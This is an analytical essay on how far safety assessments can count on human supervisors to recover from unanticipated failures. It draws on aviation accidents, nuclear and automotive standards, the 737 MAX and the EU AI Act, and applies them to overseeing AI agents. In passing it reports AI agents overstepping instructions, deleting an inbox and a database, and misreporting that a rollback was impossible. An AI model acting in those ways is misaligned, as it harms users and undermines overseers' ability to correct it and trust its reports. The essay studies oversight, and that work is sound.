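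The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. In the last seconds of flight, the aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet a minute, and it broke up and caught fire on the ground. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and 185 survived, though one survivor died of his injuries 31 days later. If everyone would otherwise have died, which seems likely, the crew prevented about 62% of the deaths.

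The NTSB then had other DC-10 pilots, including airline captains, instructors and test pilots, fly the same emergency in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction or point of touchdown separately, but controlling all three at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway, that training would not have helped, and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

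The same accident happened after United's inspectors missed a crack that had been growing in the fan disk since early in its life. They had passed the disk 760 flights earlier, when the crack was already about half an inch long. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the airline's neglect of the limits of human inspectors. The crew could respond to an engine that failed with a bang, but nothing alerted the inspectors to the crack.

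### Qantas flight 32

On November 4, 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris damaged the wing, fuel system and controls, and messages about failed systems filled the cockpit display that lists faults and how to deal with them. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the procedures. They landed safely an hour and three-quarters after the failure and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

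The crew declined to follow the instructions on the display to transfer more fuel between tanks because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. One of them had gone into the cabin to look at the wing, and a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger had pointed out a fuel leak on the screen showing the tail camera's view.

This was an easier emergency than United's. The aircraft remained controllable, the autopilot still worked, and aircraft designers already had to plan for a burst engine disc, although the damage went beyond what the official guidance predicted. There were five pilots in the cockpit, with only two of them flying. The ATSB thought those two would probably have responded much the same way on their own, though perhaps more slowly. After landing, the crew could not shut down one engine, which ran for about three hours until firefighters drowned it with foam.

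### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The closest match to the pilots' recovery from a burst engine that involves an algorithm comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20 from government records. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

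A technical fault made some of the database queries behind the score wrongly return zeros, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score screeners saw. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced, and excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

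Screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they selected calls differently. Among calls whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners used more than the displayed score to decide which cases to investigate. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Cases in which investigation should have been mandatory had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

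Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to what the screeners had besides the score. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which held the correct information even where the tool had read zeros. They had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores. Explanations might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged screeners from opening the records.

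These screeners apparently recovered without understanding the failure. The fault stayed in the system for some time, and they worked around it by forming their own view of each family. Supervisors can therefore limit the harm from an error they have not diagnosed, which counts in favour of the recovery assumption. But they have to do most of the job themselves, like the people in the aquarium study who redid the agent's task to check its answer.

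The recalculated scores may include information that nobody had at the time of the call, because details such as who the suspected perpetrator is can change afterwards. If investigations revealed some of those details, the recalculated scores would agree with the screeners' decisions partly because those decisions had changed the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think changes in case details mattered much less than the faulty queries. Social workers' later decisions provide independent support. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

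### Ordinary flights and missing records

Three successes show that recovery is possible, but an assessor who wants to grant recovery credit needs to know how often it happens. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues argue in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) that the usual records cannot show this because they consist mainly of things that went wrong. Analysts have implicated human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. That figure doesn't count the flights that pilots kept safe, though some people cite it as a reason to remove pilots.

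The report compares this to a problem the statistician Abraham Wald faced in the Second World War. Officers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because bombers hit there had not come back. Accident files have the opposite bias, since they contain the flights that crashed but few of those that landed safely.

Selective reporting can make recovery look much rarer than it is. Suppose crews recover from 950 of 1,000 dangerous failures, and investigators write up all 50 accidents but only one in a hundred recoveries. Their files will contain 50 accidents and about ten recoveries. Someone relying on those files would estimate a recovery rate of about one in six, when the true rate is 95%.

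Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers, who saw adapting to everyday disturbances as part of the job and not worth reporting. The NASA team took its figure for how often malfunctions occur from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a working group from the US regulator, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions. Trained observers who sat in cockpits on normal flights had recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of them. Crews nearly always handled these malfunctions without trouble.

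The working group also found a malfunction in over half of the major incidents it reviewed, in which the pilots had contained the risk. Investigators had named a malfunction as a factor in only 15% of the accidents. Anyone who read only the accident reports would miss many of the malfunctions that crews survived. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because an observer notes any malfunction, while an accident investigator notes only those that contributed to the accident.

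This is good evidence that trained crews cope with malfunctions, but most of those malfunctions were anticipated, and the crews usually had a checklist for them. The working group lists a few cases in which crews had no checklist, including a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005. A software fault let the flight computers use readings from a sensor already known to be faulty, and the aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific guidance. The crew recovered by using general knowledge and skill. The working group had also heard concerns that failures without a checklist were becoming more common as aircraft systems grew more interconnected.

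*Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) cites a 2021 analysis according to which pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. That ratio is not a recovery rate, because many malfunctions would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them for the rest of the flight, and nobody knows how many. *The Important Data You Don't See* (ALPA, 2024) also argues that pilots routinely prevent accidents, but ALPA is a pilots' union and has an interest in that conclusion.

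Famous rescues make human supervisors look better at recovering from failures than they usually are. People remember flight 232 because its crew did something that hardly anyone could have done. The crew was also lucky to have an instructor in first class. An assessor who takes the flight as evidence of what supervisors can do will overestimate most of them. The NTSB's simulator tests are valuable because they show how other qualified pilots fared with the same failure. Accident files distort the picture the other way, since they describe failures such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in detail.

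Databases of AI incidents leave out cases in which a user stopped an AI agent in time, while dramatic rescues tend to be overreported because they make good stories. But agents keep logs, so their makers could count successes more easily than airlines can. For example, Anthropic's 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions included some in which an employee had refused the action.

### What the successful supervisors had

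The three cases share most of these five features: a clear signal that something was wrong, time to respond, a source of information independent of the failed part, practised skill, and a means of control that still worked.

| Feature | United 232 | Qantas 32 | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | A bang, and hydraulic gauges at zero | Two bangs, and many fault messages | None |
| Time | 44 minutes | An hour and three-quarters | Enough to look up the family's records |
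| Independent information | Gauges, and a look at the wings and tail | A look at the wing, and the tail camera | The call and the county's records |
| Practised skill | Four pilots with 15,000 to 30,000 flying hours each | Five pilots, two of them there to check others | Training in deciding without a score |
| Working control | Thrust from two engines | Autopilot and most flight controls | The decision itself, sometimes with a supervisor's approval |

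The absence of these features ought to worry an assessor, but we can't conclude from the successful cases alone that the features cause recovery, because some failed recoveries had several of them too. Knight Capital's staff, for example, had time and a working control and still made things worse.

People supervising AI agents have a clear signal only when a failure is visible, like the failed checks in *Looks Fine to Me*. The Allegheny screeners managed without a signal because they examined every case anyway. Few users of coding agents examine everything, since the agents are supposed to save them that work.

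The time people have to intervene varies even more. An agent can delete a database in seconds, but a defect in finished code may do no harm until someone puts the code into use. In Allegheny County, the score had no effect until a screener made a decision, so screeners didn't have to act faster than the tool. An agent that drafts a change and waits for approval puts its user in a similar position, as long as the user reviews the change before approving it.

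Whether the controls work depends mostly on how someone set up the agent beforehand. The Meta director whose inbox an agent was deleting had a working control, but it was on a computer elsewhere. The Qantas crew could reach their controls, but one engine did not respond to the switch.

Many users have the skill to do the task themselves, though few practise taking over from an agent. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well as those who had learned the job without it. They could not answer this with their data, and the same doubt applies to programmers who have always worked with agents.

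Independent information is probably what users of agents most often lack. They tend to rely on the agent's summary, its record of what it did, and tests that it may have written. All three can contain the agent's mistake, as the record of the pizza order did. Better sources often exist, such as a row count from the database or the shop's confirmation email, but someone has to check them. Jason Lemkin got his database back by trying the rollback instead of trusting the Replit agent's claim that it would not work.

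## How aviation, nuclear power and car makers count on a human response

People who design reactors, cars and airliners have to decide in advance whether to count on someone recovering from a failure, because this affects how much protective machinery they build. Suppose a fault would cause an accident once every 100 years if nobody stepped in. If the assessor accepts that the crew will recover nine times out of ten, the estimate falls to once every 1,000 years, and the plant may not need another automatic safeguard. Relying on the crew costs much less than installing a second set of pumps, so regulators and standards bodies have written rules about when an assessor may give credit for recovery.

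Nuclear regulators limit how much a safety analysis can rely on operators, based on how much time they would have to act. Car makers estimate what share of drivers could cope with a failure. Aviation authorities have let manufacturers assume that a trained crew will respond correctly, an assumption that proved wrong in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Nuclear plants: no credit in the first minutes

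A nuclear plant's safety analysis must assume that operators take no action for a while after a serious event, such as a break in a cooling pipe. Operators may act sooner, but the plant must stay safe if they don't.

An American Nuclear Society standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, covers how soon after an event begins a nuclear plant's safety analysis can count on operators to act. Its earlier editions assumed no operator action for roughly the first five minutes after a fairly common event and the first 20 minutes after the most severe kind. They then allowed about a minute for each switch or valve that operators had to work. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has a simpler principle that safety systems should start and work without human help if a fault can do its damage in less than about 30 minutes.

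An advantage of these rules is that they don't require anyone to predict the fault. If a plant can stay safe for half an hour without human action, its operators have that time even when they have never heard of the fault, provided the automatic systems can cope with it and the operators leave them running. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because a reading suggested that there was too much water in the system. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room gave the impression that it had closed. Nobody shut off the leak for about two hours and twenty minutes, and part of the core melted.

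The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets plants count on operator actions if they can show that the actions are feasible, including that operators would have more time than they need. For actions during a fire, the NRC's guidance calls for a walk-through by a real crew and for extra time, because a rehearsal can't reproduce the smoke or the confusion.

Digital protection systems shut a nuclear reactor down in an emergency. Several redundant channels may run the same software, so one bug could disable them all. NRC reviewers don't need to know what the bug is, because the applicant has to assume that the software fails in every channel during an accident and show that operators could still protect the plant with displays and switches that don't depend on it. The applicant first does this by analysis and later has licensed crews run the scenario in a simulator. If the crews would have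 less than 30 minutes to spare, the reviewers look more closely.

This is about as close as nuclear practice comes to crediting a human response to an unanticipated failure. The crew must have information and controls that the failure cannot affect, as the crew of United flight 232 and the Allegheny County call screeners did. Even so, nuclear crews practise on accidents that somebody chose and programmed into the simulator.

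### A curve for diagnosing trouble

Nuclear analysts also estimate how likely operators are to fail. Many have used the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC. Their method, THERP, includes a curve for the chance that a control-room crew has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after the alarms go off.

| Minutes since the alarms | Standard estimate of failure | Upper bound |
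|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

The standard estimate applies to events that all the operators have practised in a simulator as part of their regular retraining. The upper bound applies if training doesn't cover the event, or covered it only when the operators first qualified. The lower bound applies to well-known events that every crew has practised and can recognise. The handbook's example is the accident at Three Mile Island four years earlier, which the crew there had failed to diagnose for more than two hours.

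Using this curve for a failure nobody has described would be a mistake. It measures time from an alarm, so it doesn't cover silent failures. Its figures also come mostly from expert judgement, not from timing crews, so they are rough even for practised events.

The penalty for unfamiliar events looks too small as well. With half an hour available, a crew that has never trained for an event is assumed to be only ten times as likely to fail as one that has, and still to succeed 99% of the time. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, gives much higher failure rates. It starts from a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis and multiplies that by 50, to 50%, if the crew has no procedure. Misleading displays multiply it by another 50, which makes failure practically certain. These multipliers are also judgements, but when two methods give 1% and 50% for much the same situation, an assessor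 can't treat either figure as a measurement.

Another problem is that the curve keeps falling as time passes. That makes sense if crews fail because they are slow, but some fail because their displays point to the wrong cause, and waiting doesn't correct a display. If this happened in 5% of unanticipated events, the chance of failure could never fall below about 5%, however long the crew had, and after an hour it would be 500 times the standard estimate.

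### Cars: twenty drivers out of twenty

Drivers don't have half an hour, and most have had no training for a fault in the car's electronics. Engineers working under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore ask how many ordinary drivers would cope. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how controllable it is. Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the maker has to develop and test the system. For a hazard that could kill people in everyday driving, controllability makes this much difference:

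| Controllability class | Drivers or other road users expected to avoid harm | Integrity level required |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | None |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D (strictest) |

A maker who can justify C1 instead of C3 can work to a level of rigour two steps lower. This amounts to recovery credit, and the standard gives some advice on how to justify it. For C2, an annex describes a test in which 20 drivers each face the failure in a given scenario. If all 20 cope, then according to the annex there is 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would.

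The arithmetic is short. If a share *p* of all drivers can cope, the chance that *n* drivers picked at random all cope is *p* to the power *n*. The lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would be a 5% fluke:

*p*^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 drivers this gives about 86%, close to the standard's figure.

| Number tested, all successful | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
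|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The 20-driver test therefore falls a little short of showing the 90% that C2 requires, which would take 29 drivers. The standard still accepts it as adequate evidence, with some justification. If exactly 90% of drivers could cope, all 20 would succeed only about 12% of the time, so a car that passes at the first attempt is probably better than that. This reasoning fails if the maker can repeat the test until the car passes. With a true rate of about 86%, a maker who ran the test five times would have a 23% chance of passing at least once.

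The standard acknowledges that a test for C1 might need too many people to be feasible. Testing the nuclear curve would be similarly impractical, because checking that no more than one crew in a thousand fails to diagnose an event within 30 minutes would mean running nearly 3,000 crews through a simulator.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 people resemble the drivers who will use the car and aren't expecting the failure. The failure surprises each driver only once, so each data point requires a new driver. The result applies only to one failure in one scenario.

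This last limit is less severe than it looks, because engineers rate a hazard by what the car does, not why. If a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway, the driver faces the same problem whichever chip or line of code caused it. The possible causes are endless, but the list of things a car can do wrong is fairly short, so testing how drivers handle each one could in principle cover causes that nobody has thought of. None of the three industries has a better argument for counting on people to handle unanticipated failures.

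The argument holds only if the car's movement is nearly all the driver has to deal with, and if the driver is already driving and has a practised response such as braking or steering. These drivers are quite unlike people who only watch a machine work. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that do something dangerous when nothing has broken, such as braking because a camera misread a harmless object. Skraaning and Jamieson would call this a systemic failure, a kind they found missing from experiments on automation.

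### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also judged how pilots would respond from the aircraft's behaviour, without considering its cause. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how this went wrong. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and either of two sensors gave a high enough angle-of-attack reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

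Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS ran when it shouldn't, up to the limit of its authority. They rated this hazard "major", meaning that it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload. The two higher ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". On the scale that certification engineers commonly use, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. The rating therefore strongly influenced whether MCAS could rely on one sensor.

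Boeing's rating depended on recovery credit. The company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it normally with the controls, trim away the extra force at once, and follow their memorised procedures if the movement continued. For a runaway stabiliser, those procedures were to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot, set two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor, and trim by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules and guidance.

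The company also tested them in an engineering simulator, moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would. Pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. In March 2016 Boeing decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at low speed, had pilots evaluate it again, and kept the rating.

Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it never simulated the faulty sensor that might set off MCAS. A false angle-of-attack signal also triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included any of these alarms.

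In October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia began reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. After countering several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches, put them back to normal, saw the problem return almost immediately and set them again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way with manual trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing readings and a warning light.

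A different crew flew the same aircraft on October 29 as flight 610. They asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed it back up each time, but not fully after the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

Nine days later the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual that described the signs of a false reading and instructed pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off. The captain started trimming against the first nose-down movement about 12 seconds after it began. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on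 the column. About half a minute before the crash, somebody apparently turned the electric trim back on, presumably to use it against the nose-down force. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

The three crews had each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The first recovered, but only after several stabiliser movements and some experimenting. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, which probably looked less like a runaway than the continuous movement the procedure was for. Each crew also had to deal with several alarms, all indicating problems other than the stabiliser.

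Boeing had foreseen the hazard and tested pilots on it, but it had not thought through the cause, so it did not know what the crew would see and hear. The failure was therefore unanticipated, if failures are described in enough detail that a test would have exposed them. Testing by effect is still a good idea, but the effect has to include the alarms and false readings that come with the movement. Those depend on the cause, so there is less hope that a short list of effects can stand in for an endless list of causes. Flight 302 is more discouraging in one respect, because by then the failure was anticipated and a response had been prepared. The crew seem to have started that response, but it did not save them.

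The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers should review every case, on the MAX or any other airliner, where they had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly. They should consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might do something else. The FAA should pass this on to other countries' regulators. It should develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. It should also set standards for cockpit systems that help crews see which problem to deal with first, and require such systems. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out the need for better methods in 2002.

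### Where the four seconds came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined the FAA's certification of the aircraft. The FAA had convened the review panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's chair wrote that designers should prioritize eliminating hazards, "minimizing reliance on pilot action as primary means of risk mitigation." The panel also thought the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots respond was out of date.

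GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from a working group of aircraft manufacturers and suppliers, reviews the panel's findings. FAA guidance for test flights has the test pilot wait before responding to a malfunction, to allow at least one second for recognising it and one to three seconds for reacting. The panel observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. But an airline pilot on a routine flight is not expecting a malfunction, whereas a test pilot knows which one is coming and what to do about it.

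The panel could not find any studies that supported the guidance. Several FAA studies had found that private and other general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. A NASA study of airline pilots had also found response times much longer than the guidance allowed, even for events the pilots were expecting. The 12 seconds before the captain of flight 302 began trimming seem ordinary by comparison.

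Nuclear regulators don't count on a control-room operator to act for the first several minutes, or in Britain for about the first half hour, while aviation engineers counted on a pilot to respond within four seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, because a pilot who feels the nose drop can pull back without knowing why, as a driver can brake, and an aircraft close to the ground can't always wait. But to switch MCAS off, the crews had to diagnose the trim as the problem, and on the nuclear curve a crew has no chance of diagnosing a problem in the first minute.

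A longer figure than four seconds would have the same problem. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the research for the FAA and concluded that the more specific a finding is, such as how many seconds pilots take to respond in a given situation, the less it applies to other situations. Consistent with this, GAMA recommended that manufacturers show how long representative pilots take to respond to each failure when it surprises them in realistic conditions.

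### What changed after the crashes

The aircraft was easier to change than the method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, it was grounded worldwide for 20 months. Boeing rewrote the MCAS software to add layers of protection. Congress later required further changes, including a calculated angle of attack to compare with the sensor readings and a way for crews to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA set out its plan for making these changes in *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*, a notice from December 2025, seven years after the first crash.

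Most of the visible work on the method has come from industry. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) explains how to identify the errors a crew might make in each task and rate their consequences with and without safeguards. It advises manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error. Nuclear analysts have estimated such probabilities since THERP, but the diagnosis curve was based on so little data that aviation's refusal to do the same seems wise.

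Engineers can normally accept a severe equipment failure if it is rare enough, but without probabilities, they mostly can't accept severe crew errors on the same basis. The report recommends that an error made in normal conditions should have consequences no worse than "major", except for errors so unlikely that nobody would reasonably expect them in service. It sets no such limit for errors made while responding to a failure, on the grounds that the failure already has its own severity, yet this is the case in which an assessor would grant recovery credit. It also recommends considering one error at a time, so an assessment could easily overlook a crew misreading several alarms at once.

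GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends using airline pilots in simulator tests because they most closely match future users. Their experience should vary, and some should have barely enough hours to fly the type. Test pilots who helped develop the design or the scenarios should not take part. Trainers should also avoid dwelling on one alert in a briefing, since that could lead crews to expect it. These steps would have made Boeing's tests more realistic, but only if the tests had included the sensor fault.

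The report suggests three to five crews for a certification test, in line with European guidance. By the same calculation as for the 20 drivers, five successes out of five show only that at least 55% of crews would cope, and three out of three show only 37%. An error that one crew in five would make has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing among five crews. The earlier GAMA report acknowledges that tests may miss infrequent errors. Testing so few crews is reasonable if the purpose is to find faults in the design, but it is a poor basis for assuming that pilots will respond correctly.

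The people running a test of human response can also bias the results. In 2020, majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the work to return the 737 MAX to service.

Some in the industry would rather train pilots for the unexpected. Under competency-based training, instructors assess general abilities such as problem solving and managing workload, not just a list of set manoeuvres. FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods* quotes a Boeing training director who argues that a pilot who handles an electrical fault well should be able to apply the same skills to a fault that nobody thought possible. The article mentions a JetBlue Airbus A320 that went into an uncontrolled descent in October 2025, possibly because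 solar radiation had affected a flight-control computer. The method has wide support outside the United States, but the FAA has not fully endorsed it, and pilots' unions are wary of moving too fast. Boeing also has an interest in the argument because it sells training. Qantas flight 32 makes it plausible that general skills carry over to strange failures, but proving it would require testing pilots on failures they had not trained for.

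In December 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots. The same act bars the FAA from certifying a new large airliner unless the applicant's assumptions about pilot response times are realistic and based on test data or other technical evidence. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a page updated in November 2024, claims some progress, including more scrutiny of assumed response times and the use of airline pilots of varying experience when the agency sets training requirements. But AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a Transportation Department review found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react in abnormal situations.

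The FAA planned to issue new guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, as Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, but there is no clear sign that it did. The FAA's list of guidance, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, updated in September 2025, still included both documents with the old response times and had no new title on the subject. A year later, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, but the agency could have finished a document in between, and it lists draft advisory circulars separately. The rule on modified aircraft, which had the same deadline, also seems to be late, since the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still adding to its recommendations in its *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026).

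The delay matters because the act's ban on certifying airliners without realistic response times does not begin until the day after the FAA issues regulations based on the expert review. The act also lets the FAA decide which regulations are necessary.

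## Laws and safety cases for AI that rely on human supervisors

Congress has told the FAA to find out whether pilots respond as aircraft makers assume. The EU's AI Act also relies on people to respond when a system fails, but Article 14, its rule on human oversight, does not require evidence that they will respond as expected.

The rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Most coding agents probably fall outside it, so it would not have helped PocketOS. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. This comes close to writing the recovery assumption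 into law, since people are supposed to deal with the risks that the other safeguards don't remove.

### What Article 14 leaves unproved

The developer must supply the system so that its supervisors are "enabled" to do five things. Each raises a question that the article leaves open.

| Supervisors must be able to | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Whether an unexpected failure shows in anything they monitor |
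| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output | Whether awareness makes them check more |
| Interpret its output correctly | Whether the output holds any trace of the error |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they can do so before the harm is irreversible |
| Stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | Whether they know when to, and whether halting is safe |

The provision on over-reliance, or automation bias, is the weakest. It requires only that supervisors be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that they be able to resist it. Written instructions warned the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, but they missed most of the silent defects anyway.

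A developer could arguably comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by providing a good manual, a clear display and a stop button. The article does not oblige anyone to measure how often supervisors with that equipment notice a failure, though a strict regulator might read such a duty into the word "effectively". The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but such supervisors may still miss a failure.

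For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less than it seems to if both people compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.

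None of this binds anybody yet. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, from the law firm White & Case, explains that the EU fast-tracked an amendment to postpone it. The amendment took effect on July 27. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give the new date as December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a product under EU safety rules have until August 2, 2028.

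### Cover for flawed systems

The EU is far from alone in relying on such rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm.

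Green's point about supervisors' ability is too strong if it applies to everyone. The call screeners in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's wrong scores, but they had learned the job without the tool and had each family's records. A rule that merely requires a person in the loop does not distinguish between these screeners and someone who sees only the score. Green's second objection still holds, because an agency gets the same legal cover whether or not its supervisors catch errors.

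*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the supervisor, as the nearest human operator, can be blamed for an accident even if they had little control over what the technology did. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. An Associated Press report on the regulator's findings began with the operators, who "could not tell what was happening in the reactor", and mentioned the design of the control room only at the end. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The plant's managers had also known for weeks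 about the clogging that started the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is too late for anyone to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

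The operator was partly to blame, and the idea of a moral crumple zone allows for that. The idea matters for recovery because if an investigation stops at the operator, the next operator will face the same displays, staffing and time limits. This nearly happened after the F-18 shootdown, when the Army's board wanted the tactical director reprimanded for a mistake caused largely by the director's training.

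### A right answer from one fly

Passi and Singh (2026) apply Elish's idea to AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that builders rely on users for safety without giving them the means to supervise. They say effective oversight requires users to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. Builders tend to provide for intervention, with pause buttons and approval prompts, because a prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

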